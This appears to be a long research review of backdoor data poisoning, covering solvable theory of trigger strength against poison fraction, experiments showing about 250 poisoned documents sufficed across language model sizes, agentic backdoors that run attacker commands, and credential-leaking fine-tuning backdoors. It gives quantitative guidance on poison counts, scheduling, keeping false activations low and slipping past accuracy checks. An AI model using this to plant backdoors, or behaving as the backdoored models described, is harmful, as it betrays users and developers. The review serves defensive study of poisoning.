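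It is also unknown whether a developer could detect the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues leave evading detection to future work. A simple check on length would catch examples as long as those in the table, but not the shorter ones that worked in the experiments. The shorter ones may still stand out in other ways, because they point in a random direction and needn't resemble an ordinary image or email.

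## Fewer examples, stronger triggers: an exactly solved model

In the proof by Peinemann and colleagues, one very long poisoned example replaces many ordinary ones, but the proof gives only a length that is certain to be enough. Seddik and Seddik used a model simple enough to solve exactly to calculate how strong a trigger must be at each poison fraction. When poison is rare, the trigger can be much weaker if the learner adapts its features, the quantities it computes from an input before making a decision. Seddik and Seddik suggest that this helps explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size Souly and colleagues tried, but their formulas provide only limited support for this explanation.

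### The data and the two learners

The training data form two clouds of equal size, one for each class, with normally distributed noise around each centre. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, which we use as the unit of distance. S is the distance from each centre to the boundary halfway between them. If S is 1.5, the best classifier gets 93.3% of clean inputs right.

The attacker picks a fraction π of one class at random, moves each chosen example a distance α in the trigger direction and gives it the other class's label. Since π covers only one class, poison makes up π/2 of all the training data. To use the backdoor, the attacker moves a new input the same distance in the same direction. The main results concern a trigger that has no effect on an unpoisoned classifier because it is at right angles to the line between the two centres. A trigger pointing towards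 the target class would also make an unpoisoned classifier misclassify inputs, so it wouldn't be a true backdoor.

One learner is linear and gives an input x the score w·x + c. The other, a quadratic neuron, adds a squared term:

score = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here u is a direction, and the squared term measures how far the input lies along it, regardless of sign. Both learners minimise the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 for the attacked class and −1 for the target class. They assign an input with a negative score to the target class.

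Seddik and Seddik use the two learners to represent two ways a neural network can train. The linear learner represents lazy learning, in which the network's internal representations barely change and the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting weights (*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, 2025). The quadratic neuron, with u set to the direction most sensitive to the trigger, represents feature learning, or the rich regime, in which the network develops features suited to the task. The size of the initial weights and the learning rate both affect which of these happens, according to *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025).

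### Why the learners respond differently

In the linear learner, the poisoned examples shift the weight in the trigger direction. The shift grows with their number and with how far each one lies in that direction, so the weight is at first proportional to πα. The trigger then changes a new input's score by α times this weight, an effect proportional to πα², which Seddik and Seddik call the trigger energy.

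The quadratic neuron uses the squared distance along the trigger direction. In clean data, both classes have the same spread in that direction, so the squared distance doesn't help tell them apart and β is zero. Poisoned examples have a squared distance of about α², which makes the squared distance useful for predicting the false label, and β grows in proportion to πα². A new triggered input also has a squared distance of about α², so its score changes in proportion to πα⁴.

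A quadratic neuron with a fixed, randomly chosen u gains almost nothing from its squared term, because a random direction barely overlaps with the trigger. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, the overlap is typically less than 2%.

In both cases, poison barely reduces clean accuracy when it is rare. It slightly shifts the boundary between the two clouds, which adds errors in one class and removes almost exactly as many in the other, so clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

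### The budget curve

The budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a target attack success rate at each poison fraction. Holding πα² or πα⁴ constant gives its shape:

linear learner: α is proportional to π^(−1/2)

feature learner: α is proportional to π^(−1/4)

With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger for the linear learner but only about 3.2 times stronger for the feature learner. The guarantee for a single poisoned example requires a stronger trigger than either, because the trigger's length must grow in direct proportion to the amount of clean data.

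The gap between the learners widens as poison becomes rarer. With S = 1.5 and a target success rate of 90%, an attacker who poisons 0.01% of one class needs a trigger of about 250 noise standard deviations against the linear learner and about 19 against the feature learner. At 0.0001%, the figures are about 2,500 and 60. An auditor who assumed a linear learner would therefore expect a far more conspicuous trigger than an attacker needs against a feature learner.

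As in the results of Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues, triggers can be smallest in directions where the data vary little, because one standard deviation of noise is a smaller change to the input there. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers can be smaller in high-variance directions, but their formula implies the reverse.

### A formula for diminishing returns

For the linear learner, the calculation also gives a complete attack success curve. When poison is rare and the trigger strong,

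attack success = Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2) )

where e = πα² is the trigger energy and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With S = 1.5, inputs from the attacked class have a mean score of 0.69 without the trigger and a standard deviation of 0.46. The mean is thus 1.5 standard deviations above zero, which is where the −S comes from. Even without poison, 6.7% of these inputs score below zero and count as successes.

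A fully learned trigger lowers the average score by 1.69, to the target label of −1. This fall is (1 + 2S²)/S = 3.67 standard deviations. The learner achieves a fraction e/(e + 2) of it, which is the share of variation in the trigger direction that comes from the poison. Poisoned examples contribute πα²/2 = e/2 to that variation and ordinary noise contributes 1, so the share is (e/2)/(e/2 + 1) = e/(e + 2).

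The table applies the formula to a training set of 16,000 examples, half in each class, with a trigger of 20 noise standard deviations.

| Trigger energy e | Poisoned examples | Share of the possible fall | Attack success | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 33% | 39% | |
| 2 | 40 | 50% | 63% | 24 |
| 4 | 80 | 67% | 83% | 20 |
| 8 | 160 | 80% | 92% | 10 |
| 16 | 320 | 89% | 96% | 4 |

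The first 20 poisoned examples add about 1.6 percentage points of attack success each, and the last 160 add about 0.02 each. Returns increase only at the start, until attack success reaches about 24%. In the middle of the curve, the gain from doubling the number of poisoned examples falls within the 15 to 28 points typical of the image experiments.

In the formula, the success rate flattens for two of the reasons suggested for the image experiments. The term e/(e + 2) grows more slowly as the learner fits the poison, and Φ has little room to rise when success is already high. For S = 1.5, success also cannot exceed about 98.5%, because noise leaves a few triggered inputs with positive scores even when the average is −1. Feature learning has the same limit and the same success formula, except that πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4) replaces e/(e + 2), so it reaches any given success rate with less poison.

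The ceiling is at least 97.7% for every value of S, so the formula can't explain a curve that levels off much lower, as the hate-speech curve seemed to do at about 60%. The ceiling may also result from the squared loss, which, unlike the logistic loss, penalises a learner for giving a poisoned example a score below −1 even though the prediction matches the label.

The curve is also more gradual than some measured ones. With S = 1.5, raising success from 31% to 92% takes about ten times as much poison, while Lelle's language model made the same gain when the number of poisoned examples rose from 15 to 23. The curve is steeper when the classes are further apart, and with S = 5 the same gain in success takes about twice as much poison.

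### Tests on synthetic data and images

Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on synthetic clouds and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class averages and the noise, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from normal distributions with those values. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear learner and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

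This is good evidence that the algebra is right and that 10,000 examples are enough for it to apply, but weak evidence about images, because the artificial points were generated with the normal noise that the theory assumes. The poison fractions were also much higher than the ones that are most worrying for large datasets.

A separate table of success rates provides a simple check of the two energies. On the synthetic data, Seddik and Seddik poisoned 1% of one class with a trigger of strength 5, and 5% with a trigger of strength 3. The attack with the weaker trigger has the larger πα² (0.45 against 0.25), while the one with the stronger trigger has the larger πα⁴ (6.25 against 4.05). As the theory predicts, the weaker trigger succeeded more often on the linear learner (43% against 33%), and the stronger trigger succeeded slightly more often on the feature learner (70% against 67%).

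The size of the effect matches the theory less well. If the synthetic data used the same settings as the paper's theoretical plots, the linear learner's success at 1% poison and strength 5 should have been about 14%, less than half the reported 33%.

On the image datasets, the feature learner was far more vulnerable. With 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, attacks on MNIST succeeded 97% of the time against the feature learner and 15% against the linear one. The theory gives the two learners the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST the feature learner's was 97% and the linear learner's was 85%, so they must differ in more than their response to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were 53% for the feature learner and 33% for the linear one, but the linear learner misclassified 34% of clean images, so ordinary mistakes could explain most of the attack's apparent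 success against it.

Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network in both regimes on all four datasets. The version that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction they tested. This is their most direct evidence that the ordering holds beyond a single neuron, though it doesn't establish that real networks have an exponent of −1/4.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes unlimited training data, and this matters most when poison is rare. For the 20-standard-deviation trigger in the table above, the feature learner needs 200 times less poison than the linear one. The formula puts the requirement for 83% success on 16,000 examples at 0.4 of a poisoned example. It leaves out the difficulty a real learner has in picking out the trigger from a few noisy examples.

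Setting u by hand is another simplification. To check it, Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, with 10% of one class poisoned. The learned direction's overlap with the ideal one fell from 0.95 at trigger strength 4 to 0.64 at strength 16, but attack success was still within 3 percentage points of the best possible. Partial alignment is often enough because the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.1 when the attacker poisons 0.01% of one class. However, this check again used unlimited data, and it doesn't show that training would find the trigger with only 0.01% poisoned.

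The comparison also doesn't separate two differences between the learners, since one of them both adapts its features and responds to squares. A wide network with fixed features has many randomly oriented units, and with enough of them, a weighted sum of their squares can reproduce the squared distance along any direction, including the trigger's. Given enough data, such a lazy network could therefore also respond to πα⁴. In practice, feature learning may help by finding the right direction with fewer units and less data.

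Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a learner of this kind, with fixed features but a nonlinear response to its inputs. If the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples, and clean examples have little influence near them, the change in a triggered input's score is proportional to

m / (nλ + km)

where n is the size of the training set, λ is the strength of regularisation and k measures the similarity of the poisoned examples to each other. The effect rises steadily at first and then levels off, as in the linear formula. As with the one-weight spam filter, the same number of poisoned examples works at any dataset size if the total penalty, here nλ, stays constant. A constant poison count is therefore possible without feature learning.

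### Does this explain constant counts in language models?

Suppose an attacker has a fixed number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data grows 20-fold, so the poison fraction falls to about a twentieth of its original value. According to the budget curves, the attacker then needs a trigger about 4.5 times as strong against the linear learner and about 2.1 times as strong against the feature learner. Feature learning makes the attack's success depend less on corpus size, but it doesn't remove the dependence.

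The result is even less favourable if the trigger strength stays fixed. Both πα² and πα⁴ are proportional to π, so both learners then need 20 times as many poisoned examples. If the attacker adds none, attack success against a feature learner falls from 92% to about 19% (again with S = 1.5). A trigger phrase does not get longer as the corpus grows, so the explanation would work only if larger models reacted more strongly to the same phrase, by an amount that happened to offset the extra clean data. That is possible, but Seddik and Seddik offer no evidence for it.

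The model also allows a simpler explanation. Clean data dilute the poison only because they vary in the trigger direction. If that variation is close to zero, even a weak trigger works at a very low poison fraction, for either learner. A strange phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text may be close to this case. The fixed-count theorem of Manoj and Blum relies on a similar condition, that triggered inputs lie outside the ordinary data. Normally distributed data are a crude description of text, so this too is only a plausible explanation.

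### When a stronger trigger weakens the backdoor

Flynn and colleagues found that too strong a training trigger weakens the backdoor, but they held the test trigger fixed. Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, so this finding need not contradict the budget curve.

The linear formula shows the effect of this choice when S is 1.5 and the attacker poisons 1% of one class. Strengths are measured in noise standard deviations.

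| Training trigger | Attack success, equally strong test trigger | Attack success, test trigger fixed at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 49% |
| 14 | 63% | 63% |
| 28 | 92% | 49% |
| 57 | 97% | 26% |

A learner gives a very strong training trigger only a small weight. A test trigger makes up for this if it is equally strong, but not if its strength is fixed. The training strength that maximizes the weight is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the poison fraction, so quadrupling the fraction about halves that strength.

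More poison can also reduce the weight on the trigger, but only under narrower conditions. In the squared-loss formulas of Flynn and colleagues, the training trigger must be well above the strength that gives the largest weight. With S = 1.5, plentiful data and almost no regularisation, the weight is largest at a trigger strength of about 4.6 if poison makes up 5% of all training data, and more poison reduces the weight only when the strength is above about 54. If poison makes up 20%, these strengths are about 2.4 and 12. Flynn and colleagues checked the effect of the poison fraction only on synthetic data.

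The weight on the trigger can shrink without lowering attack success, because extra poison also makes the learner worse at telling the true classes apart. In the same example with a training trigger of 100 and a test trigger of 5, doubling the poison from 5% to 10% slightly reduces the weight, but attack success stays at about 9%.

The two papers are therefore consistent. The formula of Flynn and colleagues reduces to e/(e + 2), as in Seddik and Seddik's linear case, when the training and test triggers are equal, there is little poison, data is plentiful and regularisation is negligible. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already derived this fraction for data with no real difference between the classes. They also observed a steep rise followed by a plateau when they poisoned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

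Flynn and colleagues include an effect that Seddik and Seddik leave out, the noise a learner picks up when it has few examples per feature. On two classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, this noise accounted for about a fifth of the variance in a logistic classifier's scores. The noise also changes how the attack affects clean accuracy, which rises as the training trigger gets stronger because poisoned examples that are easy to fit interfere less with learning the true classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the same two classes showed the same rise. An attacker who strengthens the training trigger may therefore make the backdoor harder to notice in an accuracy check, even after the attack has started to weaken.

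## Language model pretraining: 250 documents at every size tested

The constant poison count that Seddik and Seddik tried to explain comes from experiments in which Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with poisoned documents. At every model size, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor and 250 were enough, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

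### The percentage assumption

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to turn it into an assistant. Anyone can publish text on the web, so outsiders can influence pretraining much more easily than post-training.

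Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false claims. After post-training, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack clearly survived even when poison made up 0.001% of the data.

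Every model in that study was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the poison count and the poison fraction always changed together. The results therefore can't show what an attacker would need in a larger corpus. If success depends on the fraction, poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus takes 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

### Seventy-two models

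Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half that amount of data and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

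The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this during pretraining, whereas they can test a backdoor for harmful requests only once the model has learned to refuse such requests. The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens. For each model, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of its output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

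With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the 13-billion-parameter model read. The table gives the same percentage for the other sizes, with approximate rises in perplexity from the charts Anthropic published with the study.

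| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison fraction with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

Returns diminished quickly beyond 250 documents. With 500, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 at every model size, and only the smallest model had a higher rise than with 250. The additional documents mainly made the backdoor appear earlier in training.

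Each run also shows roughly how many poisoned documents a model had trained on when the backdoor appeared. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity starts to rise after about 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have had slightly too few for the backdoor to appear. Larger models seem to need slightly fewer documents, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

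### How constant is "near-constant"?

The final results alone don't rule out that the required number of documents grows with corpus size, because Souly and colleagues tested only three counts. They would have seen the same successes and failures if the smallest corpus, with 6 billion tokens, required just over 100 documents and the largest required 250. The requirement would then grow 2.5-fold while the corpus grows 43-fold, or roughly with the 0.24 power of corpus size. If this growth continued, a corpus 100 times larger than the largest tested would require about 770 documents.

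If a backdoor required a fixed percentage of the corpus, the number of poisoned documents needed would grow much faster. If the smallest corpus requires more than 100, the largest would require more than 4,300, and 250 would have failed there. The experiments therefore rule out a fixed percentage over this range, though they can't show that the number is exactly constant.

The results also can't show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters, because the poisoned documents had the same average length throughout. Measured in tokens, the results agree well with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 420,000 tokens but not with 168,000.

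The larger models also had more clean data, which might weaken the backdoor, but they might learn it from fewer examples, so the two effects could roughly cancel. The extra runs with half and double the usual data separate these effects because they change the amount of data without changing the model. Across this fourfold range of clean data, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, so dilution had little effect over that range. However, a fourfold change is small compared with the difference between these corpora and the largest ones in use.

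### A second backdoor and a wider range of mixtures

To test whether the result depends on the backdoor producing gibberish, Souly and colleagues trained a different backdoor into Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining from a checkpoint saved halfway through, which takes much less compute than training a new model, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

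How the poisoned examples were grouped into batches did make some difference. Pretraining updates the model's parameters once per batch, and each Pythia batch contains 1,024 examples. Poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison, and at higher densities the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. About 512 poisoned examples produce one update if they fill half of a batch, but five if they make up 10% of each batch, and each update lets the model build on the one before. This is still a hypothesis, and the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. In another test, attack success was high after only four updates, on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples (about 4,100 in total).

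For a real attack on pretraining, it hardly matters whether we count poisoned documents or poisoned updates. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over the 143,000 batches in Pythia's full training, there would be about an 80% chance that no two shared a batch, in which case the two counts would be equal.

In the test with fully poisoned batches, Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of earlier clean training. They started from three saved versions of Pythia, trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and used the same learning rate for each. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, so more clean training had not made the model noticeably more resistant.

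### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where testing a wide range of clean dataset sizes takes less compute. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined attack success, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

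In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a different training method. For a backdoor that made the model answer in German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

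An appendix fits formulas to these results. For Llama, with n training examples and b poisoned ones, the formula is

attack success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

The table shows what it predicts.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

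More clean data noticeably weakens an attack that uses 10 poisoned examples but barely affects one that uses 40. To reach 80% success, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest. The required number grows with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so squaring n adds only about five examples.

The formula also shows strongly diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 poisoned examples adds 42 to 44 percentage points, while going from 30 to 40 adds 5 to 8. The formula can't exceed 86%, but one Llama model with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of triggered requests. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. The table therefore summarizes the tested range and is not a basis for predictions about datasets of a trillion examples.

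The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. On GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

For each poisoned example in the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues included a clean example with a harmful request, no trigger, and a refusal. Such contrasts can help a model identify the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples that fail to create a backdoor on their own can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Other fine-tuning studies, including *SilentCall*, also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the number needed varies widely.

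### Poison at the start or the end

In the experiments above, the poisoned examples were mixed evenly with the clean ones. Concentrating them at one stage of fine-tuning generally weakened the attack. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and attack success was near zero after 100,000 clean examples. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 of them still worked at a constant learning rate. They failed if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last updates were then too small.

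Twenty poisoned examples could create a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though those at the end had no clean training after them to undo their effect. Souly and colleagues expected the reverse and have no good explanation for the result. Clean fine-tuning seems to make it harder to create a new backdoor without completely removing an existing one. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore depend on what the model learned just before them. Manoj and Blum's theorem doesn't consider this, because their learner fits the whole dataset at once and order makes no difference.

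### What survives further training

Clean pretraining also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, but slowly. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained the model on five batches of poison, then finished its normal schedule with a thousand or so batches of clean data. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each further reduction took more clean training than the last. In other runs, attack success was almost perfect every time before clean training began, but how fast it then fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison with clean data. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind of backdoor lasts longest.

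Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. These false activations soon became rare, while the real trigger still worked much of the time. A backdoor planted early in pretraining may therefore be harder to discover by accident than a recent one.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour was much more effective. As a simple stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Attack success fell below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples, and almost to zero for Pythia after 2,000. This test favoured the defender, because a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that target it.

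Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through realistic post-training. The closest evidence on its effect comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor survived two standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

### A harder behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters

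*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up so far, tests a more dangerous backdoor, for which 250 documents would probably not be enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Post-training used only clean data and included reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

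The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one attempt produced the command. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The table shows results after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
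| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely weakened the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they performed about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

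Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model with the rare-character trigger. They ran each amount once, and the run at 0.1% happened to do better than the average in the table.

| Poison fraction | Approximate number of documents | Attack success (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably noise. Even 50,000 documents had almost no effect, so this behaviour needs at least hundreds of times as many documents as gibberish does. Part of the gap arises because these documents were short, averaging about 200 tokens. It takes 2,500 of them to slightly exceed the number of poisoned tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, and 50,000 contain about 24 times as many tokens as those 250.

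These results show that 250 documents is not a general figure for language models. But Hu and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data, so the required number could be very large and still not depend on the size of the corpus.

The effect of model size also supports part of the cancelling explanation. With the same data and poison, larger models learned or retained the backdoor better. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend for the attack that reveals private instructions, but no clear trend for the other attacks. If larger models learn backdoors from fewer examples, this could offset some of the poison's dilution as models and corpora grow together.

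In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for poison without a trigger. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a competitor, and their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, the effect was about equally strong at every size. After supervised fine-tuning, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training data can shift a general preference but contains no examples of a backdoor's trigger. The two studies also measured different things in models of mostly different sizes, so they don't establish how persistence changes with scale.

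### Does a constant count make large models easier to attack?

Souly and colleagues partly infer their conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow. They found that the required number of documents stays about the same up to 13 billion parameters, but they did not measure whether a larger corpus makes those documents easier to insert. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* makes the weaker claim that the work "suggests" attacks may be easier than people believed.

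The inference depends on how developers select their data. The 250 documents are those in the final training set, and Graf and colleagues estimate that only a tiny share of the text an outsider tries to add to web pages would reach it. Many pages don't accept such text, and quality filters remove most of the pages that do. An attacker would need hundreds of attempts for each document that reaches the training set, though Graf and colleagues still consider this feasible with automation. They also found that using a language model to rewrite web text before training removes gibberish poison but preserves about two-thirds of poisoned factual claims. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied relies on gibberish, so it may be one of the easier kinds to filter out.

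Anthropic says attackers' main difficulty is getting any of their own text into the training data, not the exact number of examples they can add. If the number needed stays constant as models grow, attackers no longer face one obstacle that people expected to grow with scale, but getting text into the training data is no easier.

The result may also not hold for larger models or more complex backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It concludes that the study makes data supply poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a leading commercial model. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. The follow-ups by Graf and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues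 used smaller models, so they can't show whether the count stays constant above 13 billion parameters.

### Where the fraction still matters

Memorisation, another effect of inserted text, does weaken as the corpus grows. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens that included passages planted by the researchers. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised a passage less well when it appeared the same number of times. Models could also forget a passage that stopped appearing partway through training.

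The difference between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the constant count. Memorising a password means storing one exact string, which other text can gradually overwrite. A backdoor of the kind above links a distinctive trigger to a general behaviour, and hundreds of different documents reinforce that link throughout training. Clean text without the trigger is unlikely to change the link much. Nobody has tested this explanation by inserting both kinds of text into the same models.

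Researchers also describe general damage to a model in terms of the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text, with no trigger involved. The relative increase was approximately

C × (poison fraction)^a

where C and a change with the size of the model and the length of training. They used larger poison fractions than studies of backdoors do, because a few hundred documents are too few to make a large model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

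## Fine-tuning: thresholds, random seeds and the choice of examples

A fine-tuning run can take less than an hour, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Some recent studies have produced backdoors with as few as two poisoned examples, while others needed about a thousand. Two runs with the same number of poisoned examples can give very different results, because of chance in training or because the examples differ.

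Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of add-on weights called an adapter. A setting called the rank determines the adapter's size.

### Varying poisoned and clean examples separately

*SilentCall* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor made the model add a command that leaked the user's credentials. Every run made two passes through its training data. The paper then tested the model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without, and counted the backdoor as acquired if it worked on at least 90% of the triggered requests.

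Of the 161 runs, 63 produced a backdoor, all with at least 750 poisoned examples. The table groups the runs by poison fraction.

| Poison fraction | Runs | Backdoor acquired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

*SilentCall* cites the dip in success at poisoned fractions of 35% to 45% as evidence that the fraction doesn't matter. That group has only 17 runs, so the dip could easily be chance. Success otherwise rises with the fraction, but it would do so even if only the count mattered, because runs with more poisoned examples also tend to have higher fractions.

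Comparing runs at the same fraction is more informative. At a poisoned fraction of 30%, the smallest clean set (795 examples) comes with about 340 poisoned examples and the largest (3,181) with about 1,360. Almost half the runs near that fraction succeeded, but none of those with fewer than 750 poisoned examples did. This rules out a fixed fraction as the threshold, but dilution could still have a modest effect, since the clean data varied only fourfold and larger datasets also meant more training steps.

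### Clean data and false activations

The amount of clean data strongly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. The next table shows how often the 63 models that acquired the backdoor issued the extra command without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Models with the backdoor | Models with at most 2% false activations | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
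| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

This is probably because only clean examples penalise the model for adding the extra command when the trigger is absent. If there are few clean examples, the model can fit most of its training data by adding the command every time, which its owner would soon notice.

*SilentCall* concludes that a backdoor stays tied to its trigger as long as poisoned examples don't outnumber clean ones. False activations were at most 2% in 31 of the 36 models that met this condition and in 7 of the 27 that didn't. But 23 of those 36 models had the largest clean set, which the poisoned examples never outnumbered. Without those 23, the first figure falls to 8 of 13.

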